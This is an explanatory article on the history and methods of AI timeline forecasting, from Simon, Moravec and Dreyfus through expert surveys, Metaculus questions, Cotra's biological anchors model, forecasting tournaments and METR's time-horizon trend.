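# AI timelines and how they became the first question in AI safety

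## What a timeline forecasts, and the predictions made before 2012

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, most often the level at which machines can do the intellectual work that people do. Computer scientists have made such forecasts since the 1950s, and philosophers, economists, professional forecasters and the heads of AI companies now make them too. The forecasts matter most to people who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, because the date determines how much time they have to do that work. In that field, "What are your timelines?" is an ordinary question for a new acquaintance, and people usually answer with a calendar year.

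### Reading a timeline

The year is shorthand. In full, a timeline is a probability distribution over dates: the forecaster divides 100% among all the years in which the thing might happen, and keeps some back for never. Suppose that at the end of 2026 an invented forecaster divides it this way:

| Period | Chance that the AI arrives in this period | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
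| 2027–2028 | 10% | 10% |
| 2029 | 9% | 19% |
| 2030 | 11% | 30% |
| 2031 | 8% | 38% |
| 2032–2034 | 12% | 50% |
| 2035–2044 | 20% | 70% |
| 2045–2064 | 20% | 90% |
| Later or never | 10% | |

Her mode, the most likely year, is 2030, since no other year has more than 9%. Her median, the date by which she gives the AI a 50% chance of having arrived, is 2034. Her 10% date is 2028 and her 90% date is 2064.

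Any of these would be an honest answer to "when?", but each would mislead. If she says 2030, a listener will think she expects AI that year, when she gives a 70% chance that it won't have arrived by the end of it. If she gives her median, as people usually do, the listener may relax until 2034, though she sees a 30% chance that AI arrives by the end of 2030. The median also hides how widely her forecast is spread. Another forecaster with the same median could be almost certain that AI will arrive between 2032 and 2037, and the two would want quite different plans. If 2034 passes without AI, that doesn't refute her forecast either, because she gave that outcome even odds.

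Survey researchers estimate the whole distribution by asking for several points on it. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked each respondent for three points, each pairing a year with a probability. They then fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

A forecaster also has to define what the date refers to. Suppose an AI runs in data centres and does any desk job better than the best people and for less money, but has no capable robot body. Companies use it for science and engineering, and within ten years it has changed the economy as much as steam and factories did. Whether the forecast event has happened depends on which of four common targets the forecaster had in mind.

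| Target | What has to be true | Does the imagined system qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | No: it cannot wire a house |
| Full automation of labour | For every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers | No: electricians and surgeons remain |
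| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work (definitions vary) | Yes |
| Transformative AI | AI changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, whatever form it takes | Yes |

The first two definitions come from the surveys that Grace and colleagues run. Both exclude work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and both ask what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. The definition of transformative AI, by contrast, depends on adoption. If governments had banned the imagined system as soon as it was finished, it would still have been AGI but not transformative AI. HLMI and full automation of labour seem to be nearly the same event, yet researchers expect them decades apart, probably in part because of how the questions are worded.

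### The first dated predictions

AI became a field of research in the mid-1950s, and its founders soon began predicting when it would reach particular goals. In a November 1957 talk, published the next year with his colleague Allen Newell, Herbert Simon made four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, and one would write music that critics thought had real aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Ten years later, no computer had done any of the first three, although psychologists had adopted computer models of the mind. In 1996, William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, forty years after Simon's prediction,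 according to *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions*.

Simon's best-known forecast comes from a 1960 essay that he reprinted in a 1965 book. He predicted that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who read the originals of many early forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, thinks people make too much of it. In context, Simon expected humans to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, including operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. This makes his economic forecast less extreme, but his technical claim was still false in 1985.

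Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". This had not happened by the 1990s, a generation later. In 1970, *Life* magazine attributed a more notorious prediction to him, that a machine would have average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he probably never said it. Muehlhauser found that Minsky vehemently denied the quote, and the same article gets Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

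The mathematician I.J. Good was unusual in giving something like a distribution. In 1959 Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half (1972 to 1989), provided that it came within a century. In 1965 Good thought it more probable than not that an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, would be built in the twentieth century. Such a machine could design better machines, which is the origin of the idea of an intelligence explosion. By 1970 Good's estimate was 1994, give or take ten years, a range that has now passed. Its central date was fifteen years later than that of the 1959 guess.

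Predictions of human-level AI then became rarer. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined has only three individual predictions from between 1971 and 1992, and all three extrapolate computer power. Two are by the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose method became a model for many later forecasts. Moravec set out its best-known version in a 1998 paper, *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?*, which starts from the retina, the part of the nervous system whose function engineers understood best.

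The retina makes about a million detections of edges or motion ten times a second. A robot vision program needs roughly 100 instructions for each, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 100 trillion instructions per second (10¹⁴). The trend in prices implied that cheap machines would have that much power in the 2020s. Ten years earlier, in the book *Mind Children*, Moravec had reached a figure a tenth as large, and had expected humanlike performance from a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and from a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, the tenfold increase in the estimate delays the forecast by only about five years.

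These forecasts have held up well as predictions about hardware. Supercomputers passed the 1988 figure in the early 2000s, but nobody had a program to run on them that could think like a person. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) point out in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* that an argument from computing power to AI works only if it includes a demonstration that AI needs no new insights, and that this step is often missing.

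Two later forecasts still have time to run. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023 without those means. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has long predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass for human in conversation, by 2029. He has a bet on this with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, and gives the same year for AGI. Armstrong and Sotala single out the Turing test prediction because it can be checked without rewording, which is rare.

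### Dreyfus and the first step

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised the early predictions at the time. In 1964 the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California where his brother Stuart worked as a computer specialist, hired him to evaluate its work on AI. Newell and Simon, whose programme he was reviewing according to Brey (2001), disliked his evaluation.

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) reviewed game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and found much the same pattern in each: impressive early results on easy cases, then difficulties, then very little progress. Newell and Simon's chess program had lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old beginner. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in the ten years since the first mechanical dictionary, and no program could yet choose the right word from context.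 Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, had written in 1960 that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but this did not happen.

Researchers took the early results as progress toward the goal. Dreyfus replied that by that standard, the first man to climb a tree was making progress toward the moon. This mistake became known as the first-step fallacy. The speed of the first few years helps predict when researchers will reach the goal only if the remaining problems are like the ones already solved, rather than harder problems of a different kind.

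Dreyfus had reasons for thinking that the rest did differ in kind. A chess player sees the board as a whole and notices an undefended rook without checking every piece, and only then starts to count out moves. A program had to count from the beginning. Betting on horses is harder for a program, because nobody can list in advance everything that might matter. The jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner, or the horse may be allergic to goldenrod. A program can never finish checking every such possibility, and if it leaves some out, it will sometimes miss what a sensible person would catch.

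Why had so many clever people failed to see this? In the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) Dreyfus traced their confidence to four assumptions:

- **Biological:** the brain works by discrete on-off operations, as a digital computer does. Dreyfus answered that neurophysiologists had already found nerve cells combining graded signals, more in the manner of an analogue device.
- **Psychological:** whatever the brain is made of, the mind works on bits of information by formal rules. The reply was that a process need not contain the calculation that describes it. Planets do not solve differential equations to stay in orbit.
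- **Epistemological:** formal rules and logical relations can express everything that anyone can understand, including skills that people exercise without knowing any rules.
- **Ontological:** the world consists of separate facts, each of which is what it is regardless of the situation. The racetrack is a fair example of why Dreyfus doubted it.

Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, responded in 1968 with *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a long, angry paper. It charged that Dreyfus almost always got the facts wrong and that a beginner could write some of the programs he called impossible. But Muehlhauser, who had expected to side with the 1965 report's detractors, ended up judging its criticisms largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. During the 1970s researchers themselves gave up on general problem solvers and turned to expert systems, narrow programs built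 from specialists' rules.

The methods that eventually worked on translation and vision came from a rival school. The Dreyfus brothers describe one camp that took problem solving as its model of intelligence and used logic, and another that simulated networks of neurons and relied on learning and statistics. The second camp's descendants now dominate AI. In *Alchemy and AI*, Wollowski (2024) judged that, as of May that year, neural networks outperformed people in three of the four areas where Dreyfus had found stagnation, with problem solving the exception.

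So Dreyfus was right about the method but, on a plain reading, wrong about digital computers. His report's summary leaves the hard areas to "computers of an entirely different sort", yet today's neural networks run on digital chips. Muehlhauser defends him by arguing that "digital computer" often meant one programmed with the techniques of the day, which is true of some passages but a stretch for that one. On chess, Dreyfus suspected that faster machines and better search were near their limit, though he allowed that only experiment could show how far they would go. Deep Blue later won largely by fast search. Dreyfus had inferred a limit from nine years of flat progress, which was also an extrapolation.

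The episode became the standard warning against predictions that give dates, because the field's founders had set the deadlines and Dreyfus had explained in print, before most of them fell, why they would be missed. Cuts in research funding followed in the 1970s. At a panel in 1984, during the expert systems boom, senior researchers coined the term "AI winter" while reminding younger colleagues of the damage overpromising had done. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes Dreyfus's critique as one of its five case studies.

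The story oversimplifies the period somewhat, because not everyone shared the founders' views. At a discussion in 1961, Minsky offered some bets on what computers would soon read, and John Pierce of Bell Labs answered, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within twenty years, 32% in twenty to fifty, and 42% later than that. John McCarthy, another founder, was saying by 1977 that such machines were five to 500 years away, a range too wide to be easily proved wrong or to plan around.

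### Ninety-five predictions as data

By 2012, researchers at the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had gathered 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI of about human ability. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of the 95 to one year. They used the date by which the forecaster gave AI a 50% chance of arriving, if there was one, and the middle of the range if the forecaster gave a range.

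Expert predictions commonly differed by fifty years. The most common forecast put AI 16 to 25 years away, accounting for 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The graphs of the two groups' predictions looked almost identical. Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to do badly, because people develop good judgement when they soon find out whether they were right, and nobody forecasting AI ever had. They also distinguished "grind", which forecasters can estimate fairly well, from insight, which they can't. Their example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859.

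The cluster of predictions about twenty years ahead is weaker evidence of bad faith than it looks. The cynical explanation is that such a date is close enough to make the forecaster's work sound important, and far enough away that nobody will check it before the forecaster retires. But a forecaster can also keep predicting a similar distance without being inconsistent. Someone who thinks every year that AI has a 3% chance of arriving in the next twelve months will always have a median about 23 years ahead (0.97^23 is just under one half).

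Another suspicion, called the Maes–Garreau law, is that people predict a wonderful technology will arrive just before they die, in time to save them. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, proposed the law in 2007. As AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* retells the story, the MIT researcher Pattie Maes plotted predictions of when minds would be uploaded into computers against the dates when the predictors would turn seventy, and they matched, but nobody kept the data. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions they studied. Only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, so the law seems to be false, at least for AI.

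AI Impacts, a research group that studies such forecasts, then reworked the collection. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* drops duplicates, survey summaries and entries that were not really about general AI, and adds a few missing predictions, for a total of 65. The older measure took the midpoint of a range, which treats "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" as fifty years apart, probably not what the speakers meant. AI Impacts instead recorded the earliest date by which a statement implied that AI was more likely than not, and the latest date at which it implied that AI was less likely than not. The medians were 2037 and 2033 respectively, compared with 2030 on the older measure.

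The Maes–Garreau law again did not hold. It implies that older people should predict shorter waits, but the correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, which is effectively zero.

Armstrong and Sotala's most pessimistic finding has held up less well. They noticed that the 15 predictions already proved wrong were spread out much like the whole set, and inferred that recent predictions probably shared the same faults. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* argues that this is a selection effect. Of the forecasts made in 1990, only those that gave AI less than 22 years could have failed by 2012, so the failed forecasts would be short ones however long the rest were. It is better to compare older and newer predictions directly. Predictions from before and after 2000 do look a similar distance ahead, but the six from before 1980 were all shorter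 than the overall median of thirty years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. This means the field's founders were indeed optimistic, and later forecasters did not simply repeat their optimism.

The new breakdown also complicates the idea that expertise makes no difference. Among predictions made since 2000, the median was 2033 for people working specifically on AGI and 2051 for other AI researchers. People who volunteered predictions publicly gave dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys. Both gaps suggest that enthusiasm affects who speaks up. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 forecasts came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, and one series of interviews from 2011 and 2012. The people who compiled the original list belonged to some of the same social circles, and a search that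 started among machine learning researchers might have found quite different dates.

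## Surveys, crowd forecasts and compute models, 2012 to 2022

A list of published predictions includes only people who chose to make one. A surveyor can avoid this by choosing a group first and then asking everyone in it. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran the first well-known survey of this kind in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to 549 people: attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most cited authors in the field. 170 of them (31%) answered. The survey asked by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and the median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

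People enthusiastic about AGI were still more likely to answer. The response rate was 65% for the AGI conferences, 29% for the most cited authors and 10% for the Greek association, so 72 of the 170 answers came from the AGI conferences. The median estimate from that group was 2040, compared with 2050 from the most cited authors.

### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace of AI Impacts set out to survey ordinary AI researchers. Her team writes to every author it can reach who has recently published at certain leading venues. These were two machine learning conferences in 2016 and 2022, and six venues in 2023. The questions have stayed almost identical, so the waves can be compared with each other, but not with Müller and Bostrom's survey. Its bar was doing most professions at a typical person's level, which is much lower than HLMI.

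| Wave | Respondents | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

AI Impacts published a fourth wave in September 2026, though its 1,580 respondents had answered in 2024. The report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, is subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

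The HLMI date barely moved between 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* first gave the 2022 figure as 2059, which later data cleaning changed to 2060. Over the next year, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, the date moved thirteen years earlier. The larger pool of venues doesn't seem to have caused this shift, since Grace and colleagues found that it made no notable difference to opinion.

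Forecasts for particular tasks moved much less. In both 2022 and 2023, the researchers estimated dates for 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry. On average the dates moved only one year earlier, and 11 moved later. Most of the milestones were already expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move. Even so, the researchers seem to have changed their minds far more about the distant goal than about the steps toward it.

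### Two questions about the same event

The strangest result in the table is the gap between its last two columns. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, yet respondents put full automation of labour more than sixty years after HLMI in every wave, and 69 years after it in the 2023 wave.

AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so individual respondents did not necessarily contradict themselves. In 2023 it received 1,714 answers about HLMI and 774 about full automation. Random groups of this size should hold similar views on average, so the difference in their answers must come from the questions.

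Grace and colleagues don't know which feature is responsible, but they suggest several. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before answering the other question, people had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an occupation that would be among the last. Thinking through hard cases may have made full automation seem further off. Some people may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them not to.

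The jobs that people named as the last to become automatable count a little against the physical-work explanation. AI researchers tended to name jobs like their own. The most popular category was "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77.

Whatever the cause, the two dates are hard to reconcile as a forecast. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether the respondents really expected AI to do everything better than people, including AI research, and then sit idle for several generations.

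A smaller change in wording also changes the forecasts. AI Impacts gave half of the respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years ("when will there be a 50% chance?"). It gave the other half fixed years and asked for probabilities ("how likely is it within 20 years?"). In 2023 the people who supplied years put the 50% point for HLMI 17 years away, and those who supplied probabilities put it 34 years away. The published forecast of 2047 gives the two versions equal weight, and nobody knows which is more accurate.

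### What the averaging does

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) examined the curve-fitting and averaging that turn the raw answers into a published date. Both steps need judgement. AI Impacts had used gamma distributions, which have only two adjustable numbers and so usually can't fit a respondent's three points exactly. A gamma curve also approaches 100% over time, so it gives no probability to AI never reaching the milestone.

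The choice of average matters too. If three experts put the chance of full automation by 2048 at 1%, 20% and 60%, the median is 20%, but the highest answer pulls the mean up to 27%. AI Impacts had used the mean. Adamczewski used the median, and pooled the answers about tasks with those about occupations, giving each set equal weight. In his analysis, the median expert gives a 20% chance that machines will be able to do all human work by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. For 2048, the middle half of the experts ranged from 1% to 60%.

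"50% by 2047" and "20% by 2048" both summarise the same survey. Most of the difference probably comes from including the occupations question in the second figure, which people who quote the 2047 date tend to leave out. Pooling the two questions doesn't resolve the contradiction between them, but the result reflects both.

### Who answers

The common complaint about these surveys is that the people who didn't take part may hold different views. In a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), an online summary of the results, one reader objected that only 15% had responded and that researchers who weren't worried about AI might never have opened the survey.

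Grace replied to this and other criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. A response rate of 15% is normal for a survey on this scale. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median of 26%, but predicted about 10% for those sent to more than 20,000 people. Her team paid respondents. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most people couldn't have stayed away because of questions about extinction. Few left when they reached those questions either, since 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end of the survey.

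Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5% chance of extinction or something similar, the same as the whole sample. Enthusiasts for AI safety therefore can't have produced that number.

This defends the survey's findings on risk better than its dates. People who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia were only 84% as likely as average to respond, and they expected HLMI eleven years sooner than everyone else, so a representative sample would have given a slightly earlier date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the separate problem that people who choose a career in AI may be unusually optimistic about what it can achieve, which a higher response rate wouldn't fix.

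### The Metaculus questions

Surveys come out every year or so at best. Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts and build a track record, updates its combined forecast continuously. Its two best-known AI questions date from 2020, and each requires a single system to pass four tests.

Anthony Aguirre's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) has the easier set of requirements. The system must pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, and score 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. It must also do as well as the top quarter of high school students on the math section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

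Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) requires a system to pass four tests. The first is a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose the machine and can send it images and audio. The system must also average 90% on a wide range of exam questions, with no subject below 75%, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems. Finally, given suitable robotic hardware and written instructions, it must assemble a detailed scale model of a Ferrari.

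When that second question opened, forecasters put general AI several decades away. By February 2025 the median forecast was April 2030, with the middle half of the probability between October 2026 and April 2038. By late October 2025 the median had moved later, to June 2033, and the middle half ran from October 2028 to June 2045. Over the same months the number of forecasters grew from about 1,500 to about 1,800. Metaculus doesn't keep a fixed panel, so part of a shift like this can come from new forecasters rather than from existing ones changing their minds.

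At the same point in October 2025, the median for weakly general AI was October 2027, more than five years earlier. People often quote this date as "when Metaculus expects AGI", dropping the word "weakly". The mistake is easy to make because the question's title contains "general AI", but a system could pass all four tests and still be unable to do most office jobs. The harder question isn't quite about AGI either, since it would exclude an AI that could do nearly all intellectual work but failed the model car task.

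### Biological anchors

Surveys and crowd forecasts give a date without showing how it was reached. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to derive one from inputs that others could inspect and change. In 2020 she circulated a draft of *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (TAI is transformative AI), which for several years was the most detailed timeline model.

Moravec had estimated the computing power needed to run something like a brain. Cotra asked instead how much computation it would take to train one, because modern AI systems get their abilities from training. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Her central estimate for the brain was 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, ten times Moravec's. From there she considered several ways in which biology might indicate the cost of training a transformative model with the methods of 2020, and gave each a weight:

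- **Lifetime (5%).** A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-3 had already used about a third of that, but a baby starts with a brain that evolution has shaped, and an untrained network doesn't.
- **Neural network (65%).** Take a model about as powerful as the brain, and use trends in machine learning to estimate how many training examples it would need. The cost depends on how long the model must act before it finds out whether it did well. Cotra gave 20% to seconds or minutes, 30% to something like hours or days, and 15% to longer periods of up to years.
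- **Genome (10%).** Similar, but the model has about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, so it needs far fewer examples.
- **Evolution (10%).** Add up the computation in every nervous system from the first neurons to the first humans. This comes to about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

She assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that even this wouldn't be enough. Each anchor was a wide distribution, and the middle of the weighted mixture was around 10³⁵ FLOP, about 300 billion times what GPT-3 had used.

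Next she estimated when anyone could afford it. A simplified version of the calculation for 2050 goes like this:

| Quantity | Starting point | Assumed trend | Value in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 10¹⁷ in 2020 | Doubles every 2.5 years | 4 × 10²⁰ |
| Largest training budget | $1 billion in 2025 | Doubles every 2 years, up to 1% of US GDP | About $500 billion |
| FLOP that the budget buys | | Product of the two rows above | 2 × 10³² |
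| Savings from better algorithms | None in 2020 | The FLOP needed halve every 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Equivalent FLOP with 2020 methods | | Product of the two rows above | 2 × 10³⁵ |

In Cotra's model, the chance that transformative AI is affordable by a given year is the share of the distribution of compute requirements that lies below the amount of compute affordable that year. In 2050 that amount reaches about the middle of the distribution, so Cotra's median was about 2050.

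This partly answers Armstrong and Sotala's complaint that arguments from computing power don't address the need for new insights. Training is a search that can find abilities nobody knows how to program, and evolution found intelligence without any insight. But the answer works only if researchers could set up a comparable search, and the evolution anchor leaves out the compute needed to simulate an environment for the animals.

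Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that the brain and an AI use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. As a comparison, he pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. Moravec had used the same kind of argument and been wrong. Yudkowsky thought AGI would probably come from methods not yet invented, which would make estimates based on the methods of 2020 irrelevant.

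Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led Open Philanthropy, replied that the report was more useful for setting bounds than for picking a year. He argued that if brute-force training with known methods would probably be affordable by the middle of the century, unforeseen ideas should mostly make AI arrive sooner. On this reading, Yudkowsky's objection is a reason to expect AI before Cotra's median, as Yudkowsky did.

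In August 2022 Cotra also shortened her timeline, moving her median to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. She had come to think that an AI good enough to automate AI research would be transformative, and that training it on short tasks might be enough. Deep learning had also kept improving with scale and showed no sign of the obstacles that might have stopped it.

The assumption about algorithms has proved the least accurate. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, a group that measures trends in the field, estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. Over six years, that rate gives nine halvings, or about a 500-fold reduction, while halving every three years gives a fourfold reduction. Yudkowsky had said that this part of the problem couldn't be forecast, and on this point he was right.

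Epoch's own models drop most of the biology. *The Direct Approach* (2023), by Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, starts from how well a language model predicts human text. The model's measured shortfall from perfect prediction shrinks predictably as training compute grows. The smaller the shortfall, the more text a judge must read to tell the model's writing from a person's. If the shortfall is 0.001 nats per word fragment, an ideal judge needs about 2,300 fragments to reach odds of ten to one, since ln 10 ÷ 0.001 ≈ 2,300. The compute needed to imitate people over the length of a scientific paper gives a rough upper bound on the compute needed to automate science, because a machine could do the research without writing like a human. The bound depends on the measured trend continuing far beyond the models that established it.

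Epoch's 2025 GATE model adds a model of the economy. Cotra had assumed a path for spending. In GATE, AI that automates some work raises output, and the extra output funds more chips and research, which automate more work. The modellers still have to choose how much computation full automation would take, a number Cotra used biology to estimate.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

By 2022 there were many forecasts of AI timelines, and the forecasters disagreed by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether argument could bring them closer to agreement. From June to October that year it ran a tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, some on AI and others on nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. Participants first forecast alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams that had to discuss their reasons. The tournament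 offered prizes for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. Forecasts for 2100 couldn't be scored in time to pay participants, so it also rewarded them for predicting what the others would say.

To avoid arguments over the definition of AGI, the organisers asked when Nick Bostrom would say that it existed. The median superforecaster gave this a 1% chance by 2030 and 21% by 2050. The AI experts gave it 46% by 2050, and months of discussion did little to narrow the gap.

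In 2025 the institute scored the forecasts whose deadlines had passed. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. On a set of benchmark questions, superforecasters had given the results that occurred an average chance of about 10%, and the experts about 25%. The largest miss was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and the experts 8.6%.

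These results favour the AI experts on questions about AI, but across all the subjects in the tournament neither group was clearly more accurate. Participants who did well on short-range questions were no more or less worried about extinction than the others. Superforecasters earn their reputation mostly on geopolitics, where it is usually right to assume that little will change, and this habit may have made their AI forecasts less accurate.

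The same difference has appeared since. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had between 2018 and 2024. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored various groups' forecasts against the previous eighteen months of AI progress. AI experts had underestimated it, and superforecasters had again underestimated it by more.

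## How forecast dates moved after ChatGPT, 2022 to 2026

Surveys and tournaments record opinion at only a few moments. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, and his colleague Eli Lifland have left a fuller record of how their dates moved. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gathers their medians for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row of the table below applies a shift of about a year and a half from the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

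| When they forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | no record |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | no record |
| November 2020 | 2030 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022, before ChatGPT | 2029 | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | no record |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
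| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The oldest entries are partly guesswork. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-machine parity by 2040, from which the project later guessed that his median was around 2070. His November 2020 date was for a "point of no return", which might come before AGI.

ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March. Kokotajlo's median forecast had already come forward about forty years between 2018 and the end of 2020, and it came forward only two more in late 2022. Lifland had been discounting short timelines because he thought people who held them were more likely to go into AI safety. His median came forward twelve years between July 2022 and January 2024. He no longer remembers exactly why, but suspects the reasons were GPT-4 and Cotra's revision of her own forecast. A few months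 later he moved to 2035, partly because he had spent time around people with shorter timelines.

### The argument for this decade

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for AGI this decade in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published in June 2024. It has roughly five steps:

1. A model's abilities depend on its effective compute, which is the computation used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms.
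2. Training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow about threefold a year, so effective compute grows about tenfold.
3. Between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, that growth took AI from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high school student.
4. Developers will also keep removing handicaps, for example by giving models time to think and the use of a computer, until a chatbot becomes more like a remote colleague.
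5. Another four years should therefore bring another jump of the same size, enough for AI to do an AI researcher's job by about 2027.

Aschenbrenner added a reason to expect AGI either this decade or much later. Spending on training can't keep multiplying once it takes a noticeable share of national income, so growth in compute has to slow in the 2030s.

The second step is based on measurements, and Epoch AI's estimate of algorithmic progress also comes to nearly threefold a year. The third step is the weak one because school years aren't a scale of machine ability. GPT-4 outperformed any teenager on law but failed at things a child can do, so nobody could say where another jump of the same size would lead.

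METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, offered a better unit in March 2025. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then have AI agents attempt the same tasks. For each model they fit a curve relating the chance of success to the time a person needs. In a simple case the curve is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + t/h)

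where t is the human time for the task and h is the model's 50% time horizon. If h is one hour, the model succeeds on 80% of fifteen-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. As Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains, METR reads the 80% horizon off the same curve, and it is always much shorter (fifteen minutes in this example). The horizon measures the length of the task for a person, and the AI may finish much faster.

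The best model of early 2025 had a 50% horizon of about an hour. If AI needs a horizon of one working month, about 167 hours, to take over a large share of software work, the horizon has to double 7.4 times (log₂ 167). That would take 52 months, until mid-2029, at METR's long-run trend from 2019 of one doubling every seven months. It would take 30 months, until around September 2027, at the more recent trend of closer to four months per doubling. Requiring 80% reliability adds about two doublings, or eight to fourteen months.

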